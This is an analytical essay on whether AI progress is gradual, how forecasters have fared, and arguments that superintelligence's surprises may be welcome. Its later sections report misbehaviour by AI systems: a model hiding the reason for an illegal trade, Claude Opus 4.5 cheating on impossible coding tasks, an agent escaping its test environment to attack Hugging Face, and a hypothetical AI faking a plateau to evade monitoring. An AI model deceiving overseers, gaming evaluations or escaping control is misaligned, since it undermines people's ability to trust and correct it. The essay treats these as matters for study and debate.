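A developer that cannot list its next model's abilities may still be able to rule out the worst kind of surprise. If AI that can transform or endanger the world always follows AI that is slightly worse at the same things, people will get some warning. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known argument for this gradual pattern in a 2018 essay on how fast AI would go from modest to overwhelming influence.

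### Why a weaker version usually comes first

Christiano argues that when a technology would be enormously valuable, many people try to build it. A slightly worse version is usually easier to build and still worth a great deal, so somebody builds that first. He therefore expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is excellent at it. By the time the excellent AI arrives, the mediocre AI will have sped up research and attracted investment, and the world will have adapted to it. The excellent AI will therefore change that world less than it would change today's.

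He turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is "slow" only compared with a one-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year, while world output now grows about 3 percent a year and takes about 23 years to double.

Most technologies in AI Impacts' study fit the argument, since large, clear jumps were rare. Nuclear weapons were an exception. A chain reaction that just fails to sustain itself produces almost no explosion, so no slightly worse bomb came first. People who expect sudden change in AI often think general intelligence has a similar threshold.

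Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, explains in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) why it matters so much whether progress is continuous. Kulveit contrasts a true step, which has nothing between the bottom and the top, with a very steep but unbroken curve that looks similar from a distance. On the steep curve there are always systems partway up, such as an AI that tends to deceive people but is bad at it.

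Systems like that would ease two of the main difficulties in alignment: developers may have to succeed on the first try, and the AI may be far smarter than they are. Developers could learn from early failures and use an aligned system of about human ability to help align its successor. Kulveit imagines a developer that constantly tests a model in training on tasks that invite deception. If the model's abilities improve continuously, it won't go from hopeless at deception to unbeatable in one training step, so the developer can stop training when the scores start to climb.

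### Training time and calendar time

All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the sudden gains during language model training that seem to count against gradual progress. For the rest, Kulveit distinguishes between continuity in calendar time and continuity in the amount of learning a system has done. Suppose a model needs 1,000 units of training to go from beginner to expert and improves a little with each. A developer that runs 10 units a day sees the change over 100 days, and one that runs 1,000 units a day sees it in one day. Kulveit's real example is DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose advance looks much less like a jump when plotted against learning effort instead of dates.

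Training time is the right measure for the developer, who can pause a run and test the model, but calendar time is what matters for everyone else. A hospital that needs three months to repair its software does not benefit from an attacker's model improving smoothly if the improvement all happens in one night.

A commenter on Kulveit's essay asked whether gradual progress would help if a new algorithm trained from nothing to the level of a preschooler in one day, then from preschooler to superintelligence the next. Kulveit replied that it would, because the developer still chooses whether to continue past human level and could stop if its monitoring were fast enough. For example, testing every hour instead of only at the end would give the developer chances to stop before the system became superintelligent.

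The reply assumes the monitoring exists and works. Kulveit suggested that a smaller AI disaster might already have persuaded developers to install it. A less hopeful commenter pointed out that a misaligned AI might fake a plateau at human level until it was much stronger. The person who proposed the two-day scenario actually expected the change to take a year or two, but thought developers would waste the time because their safety problems would be hard and competition would keep them from pausing.

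Another objection is that someone can nearly always find a smooth curve afterwards. According to one commenter, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both think superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, expect such curves to exist but don't expect them to be the ones that matter most in practice, or think anyone can pick them out in advance. OpenAI's pretraining loss, smooth for years but a poor guide to particular abilities, fits this description.

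Kulveit also says that gradual progress is not necessarily safe. Even if developers align nearly every individual system, people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand. On a gradual path, politics and daily life also become strange before the most dangerous systems arrive, so habits and institutions that work today may fail when people need them. Gradual progress provides warning, but the warning is useful only if people can recognize it and have time to act.

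### Horses, chess and the speed of a crossing

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, has collected examples of steady progress with sudden effects. Engineers improved engines for about two centuries after 1700, and for the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, about 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared. Jones saw a faster change in his own job, where Claude began to answer some of the questions that new employees had been bringing to him. Six months later, they were bringing him 80 percent fewer.

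His chess example allows a more exact check. Chess programs have gained about 50 points a year since 1985 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In 2000, Jones says, a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 percent. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

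1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. A 90 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 382 points. If the programs gain exactly 50 points a year, the grandmaster's prospects change as follows:

| Year | Program's rating compared with the grandmaster's | Grandmaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 882 below | 99% |
| 1995 | 632 below | 97% |
| 2000 | 382 below | 90% |
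| 2005 | 132 below | 68% |
| 2010 | 118 above | 34% |
| 2015 | 368 above | 11% |
| 2020 | 618 above | 3% |

The pattern matches Jones's description, but at 50 points a year it takes about 15 years instead of 10. Going from 90 percent to 10 percent requires a gain of about 763 points, or 76 a year for a decade. Jones was using round numbers, but a jump in the data may also help explain the difference. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records a jump in 2008 equal to four years' progress, in an otherwise regular series. Ten years at 50 points a year would fall 263 points short, and the jump would supply 200 of them. A small jump may therefore have made this famous example of steady progress look more sudden.

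The example supports the continuity view because someone who plotted the ratings in 1990 could have predicted that programs would catch this grandmaster in about 2008, within a few years of the actual date. It also shows why people who looked only at results were surprised. The grandmaster's expected score fell by only nine percentage points between 1990 and 2000, then by almost 80 over the next 15 years.

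Chess was also unusually easy to forecast because people and programs had ratings on the same scale. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to better than any human. Analysts could see from the ratings how far programs still had to go. Nobody has a comparable scale for running a company's research or overpowering its security team, so even a perfectly steady trend in AI ability would not show when AI will be able to do either.

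### Limits to self-improvement

Runaway self-improvement by AI would seriously weaken the case for gradual progress. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, doubts that this is near. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the current feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, and he says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

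In a simple model, each unit of progress in AI speeds up research enough to produce k further units, each of which produces k more, and so on. If k is 1 or more, this loop sustains itself. If k is less than 1, one initial unit leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − k) units. An estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself puts k at 0.1 to 0.2, so one unit of progress becomes 1.1 to 1.25.

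*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace therefore takes exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

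The last reason has held up poorly. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The other reasons have held up better. Smith also describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Progress can accelerate despite rising costs as long as companies keep increasing their spending.

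Researchers disagree about whether AI progress will become a runaway loop. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organization Forethought, compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it has to grow. It finds that the software probably improves faster, which favors a runaway loop. Naam's estimate suggests the opposite. Both sides have to infer how strong a loop between AI systems would be from data on a period when people did most of the work.

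Even a self-sustaining loop need not produce a sudden leap. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord emphasizes the generation time, which is the time one round of the loop takes. If each round doubles ability and takes a year, growth is exponential. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and ability grows without limit in that time. Ord shows that this kind of growth requires the generation time to fall rapidly toward zero. If training runs, tests or chip deliveries set a minimum generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but ability won't become infinite in a finite time. A minimum of three months would still leave very little time to respond.

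The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI research is well suited to automation because its results are easy to check. His example in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) is pretraining loss, which shows directly whether a change helped. He argues that improvements found on narrow measures tend to carry over to other tasks, as when a network design for translation also worked for images. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that most of the difficulty is in defining measures that an AI cannot game. Kaplan's comparison of Claude models partly supports Wu, since three models with nearly the same loss differed clearly in ability.

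### Institutions as a brake on effects

Another group of skeptics accepts that AI may improve very quickly but expects its effects to arrive more slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is more like electricity or the internet, which transformed society, than like a separate species.

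Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, but say that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. They reject the view, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove these limits. They think existing institutions provide stability in a turbulent period but need serious reform, and that alignment should be only one of many defenses. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, relays their example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

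If they are right, a surprising jump in what a model can do will often change people's lives gradually. The economic record gives them some support. Benjamin Todd, who scored his own and other people's AI forecasts in October, notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and that there have been none. But AI revenue has grown much faster than forecasters expected, which is harder to reconcile with a slow spread of AI.

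Slow institutions also delay some uses of AI more than others. A new drug needs regulators, hospitals and doctors to cooperate, but a cyberattack can succeed wherever a target has not repaired its systems. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and slow institutions would not have held back an attacker with the same model. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore a better reason to expect gradual benefits than gradual harms.

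### How well forecasters have done

If AI progress is continuous enough to forecast, forecasters should have a decent record. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper reviewed the first big misses in *Language models surprised us* (2023), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Half of the respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers the 18 months to October 2026. The table combines some figures from these sources. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

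| Forecaster | What they predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | MMLU (academic multiple choice), June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Superforecasters | MATH (school competition problems), June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Survey of 421 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| Survey of 421 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| Survey of 421 | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 73% |
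| Survey of 421 | Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey of 421 | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have worked quite well.

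The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one. Todd had given only a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. In an older forecasting contest on the website Metaculus, forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated such things as computing power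 and the number of publications. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports no overall bias only because these errors offset each other.

Forecasters can also learn. Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the 2021 contest behind the first two rows of the table, had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. A year later he made new predictions for both tests, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his ranges, close to the middle.

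### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's updates show how quickly a careful forecast can change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Here, an automated coder means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

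Less than three months later, they changed their minds sharply, mainly because of METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. (If progress doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80 percent of that, AI multiplied the speed by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

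All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

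These forecasts depend heavily on one assessment of one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted parts of it while preparing to sell shares to the public.

Christiano has become much more worried too. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Christiano is the person most closely associated with the gradual view, so his estimate is a reminder that gradual progress can be fast. The weaker AI systems he predicted in 2018 have appeared, but he now thinks the remaining steps may take only months.

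Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they discuss whether AI could dramatically speed up its own development through better software alone, with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil thinks this is 10 to 20 percent likely over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Patel's introduction gives similar odds for AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, about 20 percent for Erdil and over 50 percent for Kokotajlo. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040. Both think even Erdil's odds are high enough that the world needs a serious plan.

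Erdil's 10 to 20 percent chance covers three years, which is about 3 to 7 percent a year if spread evenly. Christiano's one in three is for a single year, so their odds are further apart than they may look, although Christiano was estimating the chance of superintelligence by any route.

### Jumps, or trends that nobody extended

A forecast can be too low because progress jumped above the trend, because the trend became steeper, or because the forecaster never extrapolated the trend. The last explanation is easy to reconcile with the view that progress is gradual, while a steeper trend is harder to reconcile with it. Frequent jumps would be evidence against that view.

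The clearest leap was on the MATH test in 2022. The best published score was about 7 percent, and the best unpublished score about 20 percent, until a paper reported 50 percent one day before the contest's deadline. The test's creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size. A forecaster who extended that trend would have done worse than the superforecasters.

Forecasters have more often erred by failing to extend a trend. Cotra and Piper found that experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra already expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI read forecasters' explanations of their Cybench predictions and found that many had relied on how hard the test seemed instead of projecting past scores, and that others had assumed companies would hide good results. Todd says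 that many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, because he doubted that the faster one would last.

Todd also admits to misreading the curve. On a test where scores start near zero, a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. One way to allow for this is to project the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved, and assume that they grow by the same factor each year. FrontierMath shows how much difference this makes. Before the 2025 survey, the best score was 2 percent, but OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24 percent while the survey was getting started. Extending progress from either starting point through the end of 2025 and on to September 2026 gives these predictions:

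| Method | Starting from 2% | Starting from 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of percentage points each year | 70% | 53% |
| Odds multiplied by the same factor each year | 91% | 55% |
| Actual score, September 2026 | 94% | 94% |

The 2026 result looks almost exactly on trend with the right method and the lower starting point, but it looks like a large surprise with the higher starting point. All four predictions are well above Todd's 32 percent, so any of them would have been more accurate than his judgment, provided he had waited for the scores from the end of 2025.

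Revenue seems to have grown even faster than its steep 2025 trend. The companies' combined revenue rate grew about 4.8-fold that year. At that pace it would have reached about $76 billion by the end of July 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion without counting xAI. The superforecasters, who predicted $90 billion for December, wrongly expected growth to slow to about threefold in 2026.

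The November revisions look most like a change of slope, since METR described a year of faster progress with no single leap. Lifland and colleagues find that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive by the end of 2027 even if progress only continues at its recent pace, but they say they don't yet know why their model was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that many people were correcting an old mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and warns that some people are now overreacting. He is probably right that outsiders could have revised their forecasts earlier, but they had reason to discount what companies said about themselves.

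Waiting a year to see whether superintelligence arrives will provide less evidence than people might expect. Suppose a reader considers two forecasts equally likely to be right, one giving a one in three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 and the other a 5 percent chance. If it doesn't arrive by then, the reader should still give the first forecast a 41 percent chance of having been right. AI progress before that date would be better evidence.

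To tell the explanations apart, forecasters could publish a mechanical projection next to each judgment, with the starting date and formula fixed in advance. If the projections are more accurate than the judgments and are too high as often as they are too low, forecasters' main problem has been failing to extend trends. If the projections fall further behind actual results every quarter, progress is accelerating, and Naam's case becomes much weaker. Leaps would show up as a few very large misses among many small ones. METR could also repeat its study of Anthropic with the same methods and add other companies, because a steepening trend at one developer could come from a quirk in how that developer measures itself.

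## The case that surprises from superintelligence will be mostly welcome

Few writers say outright that most surprises from superintelligence will be good, so a reader has to assemble the strongest case from several people's arguments. These arguments concern how developers select their models, how much good the public is failing to expect, how easily people have adapted so far, and how much better AI behaves than theorists once predicted. Some of the people making them are also among the most prominent in warning about AI.

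### Selection by developers

Developers train a model toward results that people want, test it, and release it if it seems useful. Skills the model picks up along the way come from the same training, so they tend to be useful too. If testing turns up something harmful, the developer can retrain the model or withhold it, so the surprises that reach the public have already been filtered.

A filter like this can greatly increase the share of surprises that are welcome. Suppose training gives a model 100 unplanned traits, half useful and half harmful. If testing removes 90 percent of the harmful ones, 50 useful traits and five harmful ones remain, so 91 percent of the surprises are welcome. If testing removes only half of the harmful ones, 67 percent are welcome.

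The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich defend the part of this argument that concerns an AI's character. Their paper *The Selfish Machine* answers Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who thinks natural selection already applies to AI. An essay with the same title explains that natural selection needs only traits that vary, pass from one generation to the next, and affect survival. AI models vary, GPT-3 descended from GPT-2, and the market eliminates weaker models. Hendrycks fears that this process will favor selfish AI.

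Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to domestication than to natural selection. Breeders have foresight, which natural selection lacks, and AI companies can choose docile, obedient and unaggressive models just as farmers chose docile cattle. The more such choices shape AI development, the less reason there is to expect selfish AI, even in a ruthless market.

However, breeders select only for what they can see. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and a developer that rewards a model for passing tests may also be rewarding a talent for looking good in tests. Developers can still correct a model's faults in the next version if those faults show up in use after release and do limited damage before then. A useful ability can also be unwelcome, since attackers would find Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits very useful.

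For today's models, selection is a good reason to expect most surprises to be welcome, given ordinary testing. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence only if people still do the selecting and can still judge what they select. Boudry and Friederich accept this limit, and agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be dangerous if they came to compete and reproduce without human supervision. Some people in the industry expect AI of roughly that kind. Axios (2026) describes a memo by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who foresees "sovereign agents" that have no owner and do not run in any single place where a person could switch them off.

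### An upside that few people expect

Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate how much good AI could do, just as they underestimate its risks. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Together, the copies would be superintelligent, even if each one were only slightly better than the best people.

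His method is to ask how much extra intelligence helps with a given task. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow gains little from more cleverness. He lists five limits of this kind:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another |
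| Lack of data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them |
| Complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from people | Laws, trial requirements and habits are slow to change |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He is most optimistic about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as CRISPR gene editing, and he thinks AI could raise that rate at least tenfold. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come much sooner. Scientists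 had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. With a tenfold increase, biology would gain 50 to 100 years' worth of major discoveries in five to ten years.

Faster thinking alone would not be enough, because waiting for experiments would slow biology much as the tasks that still need people slow AI research. Amodei gets to a tenfold gain by assuming most discoveries are independent, so AI can pursue many at once. He is very skeptical of 100 years' progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

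He worries less about clinical trials than many critics do. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because only a very large study can detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. He thinks his forecast allows for a delay of about a year per drug.

If Amodei is right, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years. He writes that this would astonish everyone except the small community of people who expected powerful AI. The public would find these very welcome surprises, though they are roughly what Amodei forecasts if things go well.

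He is less confident outside medicine. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 percent a year. Ignoring population growth, ten years of that would raise average income in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to $12,400, close to China's current level. Five years would raise it only to about $5,000. He sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently help peace and democracy, because people in a conflict can use it against each other, and better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats. His argument is therefore strongest in areas where nobody has an interest in making things worse.

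Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accuses Amodei of dismissing the hard questions about how to reach such a future. The essay does leave those questions out, but Amodei says at the start that he is sketching a world in which "everything goes right", and he calls the risks the only thing standing in the way of it. The welcome surprises he describes depend on safety work, a condition he has since stressed more. In the essay's 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the AI that worries him is the same powerful AI that would cure diseases. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he is optimistic only if governments and AI leaders take the threats more seriously. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that in November Amodei delayed Anthropic's next pretraining run by at least six weeks, mainly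 to improve security and alignment.

Whether the surprises will be good on balance depends on how likely things are to go right, and we can't learn that from Amodei's claims about biology, even if they are all true.

### Getting used to wonders

The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence overtakes people and progress becomes impossible to predict. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues that it has begun and is much less weird than it seems it should be. He bases his optimism partly on experience. People were amazed when AI could write a good paragraph, he says, and soon they were asking when it would write a good novel.

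He adds that exponential progress always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. If something doubles every year, next year's gain will equal everything gained so far and will be twice last year's gain. This is true at every point on the curve, so people can spend decades feeling that an explosion is about to begin.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) makes a similar observation about the Turing test, which asks whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation. Machines passed the popular version, and not much about the world changed. Altman also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find novel insights.

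But people can get used to things that make them worse off, so adaptation is not evidence of benefit. Altman's separate reason for expecting benefits is that AI will speed up science and raise productivity. He thinks whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that the world will grow rich fast enough to consider policies it could never have afforded before.

Mowshowitz objects that the world becomes strange when superintelligence is built, not when it is close. He doubts that people have adapted even to current AI, and thinks they mostly ignore what it can do. He is also unimpressed by Altman's reassurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, since people in 1000 BCE did both. His most serious point is that nobody can adapt to something that kills them, or to a competitor that takes what they need to live.

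He is right that the calm so far shows little. Superintelligence may be gentle, or life may stay fairly normal until it arrives and then change violently. Both hypotheses predict an ordinary 2025, so an ordinary 2025 is no reason to prefer either. It is evidence only against a third hypothesis, that machines able to converse like people would by themselves throw society into chaos.

Altman's best answer is that developers are learning as they go. He told Axios in September 2026 that AI had gone better than people expected, and that the challenge grows with the models' abilities but developers also have better tools to meet it. That is a reason for hope about superintelligence, provided the tools keep up. The 2025 essay is similarly conditional, since it suggests solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz replies that "solve alignment"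 is not a plan. He also asks how AI could both serve what humanity collectively wants and leave each user free to do as they like.

### Better behavior than theorists predicted

The older theory of AI risk gave strong reasons to expect alignment to fail. Training rewards something measurable that only roughly matches what people want, so a capable AI might learn to value the measurement, or something stranger, instead. Yudkowsky and others also expected developers to get only one try at alignment.

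Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, thinks the opposite has happened. *Will we get alignment by default*, a recorded debate, summarizes his view that models such as Claude Opus 3 are good "to their core" and that each generation of AI can help align the next. He points out that developers have used more and more reinforcement learning, which should have made the problem worse, yet models have become better at following developers' intentions.

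He also reinterprets some of the alarming experiments. In one, a model playing a stock trader came under pressure from its managers, bought shares on an illegal tip and hid the reason. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model made a reasonable guess about what the managers wanted. It almost never misbehaved when researchers' instructions strongly discouraged such behavior, but almost always did when they encouraged it.

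Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his argument that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, rather than having only one try, because new models require too much capital for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, similarly expects to improve safeguards step by step along with the models. Both arguments depend on the steps between models being fairly small.

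Garriga-Alonso comes closer than anyone else here to predicting good surprises by default. He still wants developers to do the obvious alignment work, but thinks existing methods will probably be enough. He bases this on evidence from current models and extends the conclusion to superintelligence. His opponent in the debate doubts that today's methods will work on much stronger systems and thinks there may be only one chance to find out.

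Today's models may behave well only because they are too weak to get away with behaving badly. Garriga-Alonso answers that they are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and that researchers who read the reasoning have not found plans to take over. This is a good answer as long as the reasoning is readable and honest. OpenAI does not take that for granted, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company wants the first limit on AI to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

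Models also fail in less dramatic ways. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 percent of the time, even when told to report the problem instead. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. An analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that the agent was still pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could shut it down. The incident fits Garriga-Alonso's belief that models are not out to get anyone, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they reliably do what their developers intend.

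### Trustworthy successors

Garriga-Alonso hopes that each model will help align the next. Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, describes how that could work in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Clymer takes the book's central argument to be that a far more capable AI would have options it never had in training. Developers train AI on tasks that people can grade, in situations where it cannot cause a disaster. A far more capable AI might be able to replace people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. Its training would not have covered that choice, and humans would not survive if it pursued most of the goals it might end up with.

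Clymer's more ambitious answer is for developers to build AI that is as trustworthy as the best people, even with unlimited power, and ask it to solve the rest of the problem. He imagines 10,000 copies of excellent researchers working at ten times human speed, which would do 25,000 researcher-years of work in three months. He concedes that some research has to happen in sequence, and each copy would get only two and a half years of thinking. The AIs might have to help arrange a pause to gain more time.

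A commenter complained that this assumes a solution to alignment at the start. Clymer's other route assumes less. Developers first build an AI that follows instructions on research tasks that would take an expert 12 months, while people can still check its work. They then ask it to build an AI that they can trust with 24-month tasks, and repeat the process until they have much more capable AIs that also follow instructions in other fields. No AI would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. A weaker AI could supervise a stronger one by using many copies of itself to grade a single trainee. It could also test the trainee on problems whose answers only the weaker AI has, such as forecasting events that have already happened.

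Clymer calls this a "basin of instruction following", since a partly aligned AI would settle into better alignment the way water runs to the bottom of a bowl. Whether it would do so depends on whether faults shrink or grow from one generation to the next. In a simple model,

faults in the next generation = r × faults in this one + e

where faults are the share of tasks on which the AI fails to follow instructions, r is how strongly old faults carry over, and e is the share of new faults. Suppose the first AI fails on 10 percent of tasks and each generation adds 1 percentage point of new faults. If r is 0.5, the failure rate falls and settles near 2 percent. If r is 1.2, it reaches about 60 percent after eight generations. The first AI need not be perfect, but it has to correct more faults than it passes on.

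Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of plan in their book. They think an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. Clymer replies that an AI that can do year-long research tasks, or perhaps thousands of copies of it, would be enough. He sees no clear reason why an AI that learned to follow instructions on such tasks would stop following them on similar ones, though he accepts that it might scheme by default.

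A commenter had the more specific worry that an AI could learn to write alignment plans that look right but aren't. In an early experiment, people rated whether a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball, and it learned to look as if it was holding the ball because the raters couldn't tell the difference. Clymer answers that a slightly weaker AI would check each stronger one, so people need to align only the first. But the worry applies most to that first AI, because people can't test a plan to align an AI that doesn't exist yet the way they can test a program by running it.

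The same commenter warned against treating the outcome as a coin toss. The last digit of 139 × 138 × … × 1 is certainly 0, because one of the factors is 10, but someone who hasn't thought about it might consider all ten digits equally likely. The warning is sound, but the pessimists then need an argument as decisive as that factor of 10, and Clymer could not find one in the book. He concludes that its arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere from 10 to 90 percent.

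Even the low end of that range is a weak basis for optimism, because one permanent loss of control could outweigh nine good outcomes. Clymer's argument is good evidence that superintelligence could turn out well, but he doesn't claim that we can safely assume its surprises will be good, and his argument doesn't support that assumption.

OpenAI is counting on something like Clymer's second route. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that they will need AI systems working alongside researchers to make enough progress on alignment. But Fortune (2026) reports that in September the company admitted it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned AI.

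### How far Altman still holds the optimistic view

Altman's tone varied a good deal in 2026. In June, he and Pachocki called themselves optimistic but wrote that a good future "will not happen automatically". In July, days after the attack on Hugging Face, he said superintelligence would be "hugely positive". In September, he told Axios that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress in alignment and safety would set the pace from then on.

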